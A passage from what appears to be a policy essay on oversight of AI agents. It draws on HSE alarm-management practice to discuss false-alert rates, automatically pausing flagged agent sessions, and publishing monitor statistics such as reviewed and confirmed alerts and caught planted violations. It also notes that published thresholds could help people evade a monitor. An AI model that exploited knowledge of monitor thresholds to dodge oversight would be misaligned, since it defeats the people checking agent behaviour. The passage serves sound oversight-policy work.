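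In some cases the developer should not depend on a reviewer. HSE tells its offshore inspectors to check that companies have assessed the risk before relying on an operator's response instead of an automatic safety system. An AI developer could automatically pause every flagged session that can alter live systems. At 300 false alerts a day, this would wrongly interrupt about 1 session in 3,300, which many customers might accept. If it paused all 10,000, it would interrupt 1 in 100, and customers would push for a weaker detector.

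### Published alert counts

HSE's inspectors also check whether companies have set performance indicators for their alarm systems and actively monitor them, and whether operators find the number of alarms manageable. It is unclear whether any frontier AI developer regularly publishes comparable figures. OpenAI, for instance, gave no error rates for its monitor of long-running agents.

An alert count would be hard to interpret on its own. If alerts fell from 1,000 a week to 300, the agents might be behaving better, the developer might have raised a threshold, or the monitor might have become worse at detecting problems. The sepsis alerts during the pandemic were similarly ambiguous. A developer would also need to publish the number of sessions it monitored, the share of alerts that people reviewed, the share that proved real, the share of planted violations the monitor caught, and the date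 of any change to the thresholds.

Developers have good reason to keep the exact thresholds private, since publishing them could help people evade the monitor, but monthly totals would reveal little about how to do so. A regulator could receive the thresholds in confidence and check whether the developer had raised them when reviewers fell behind.
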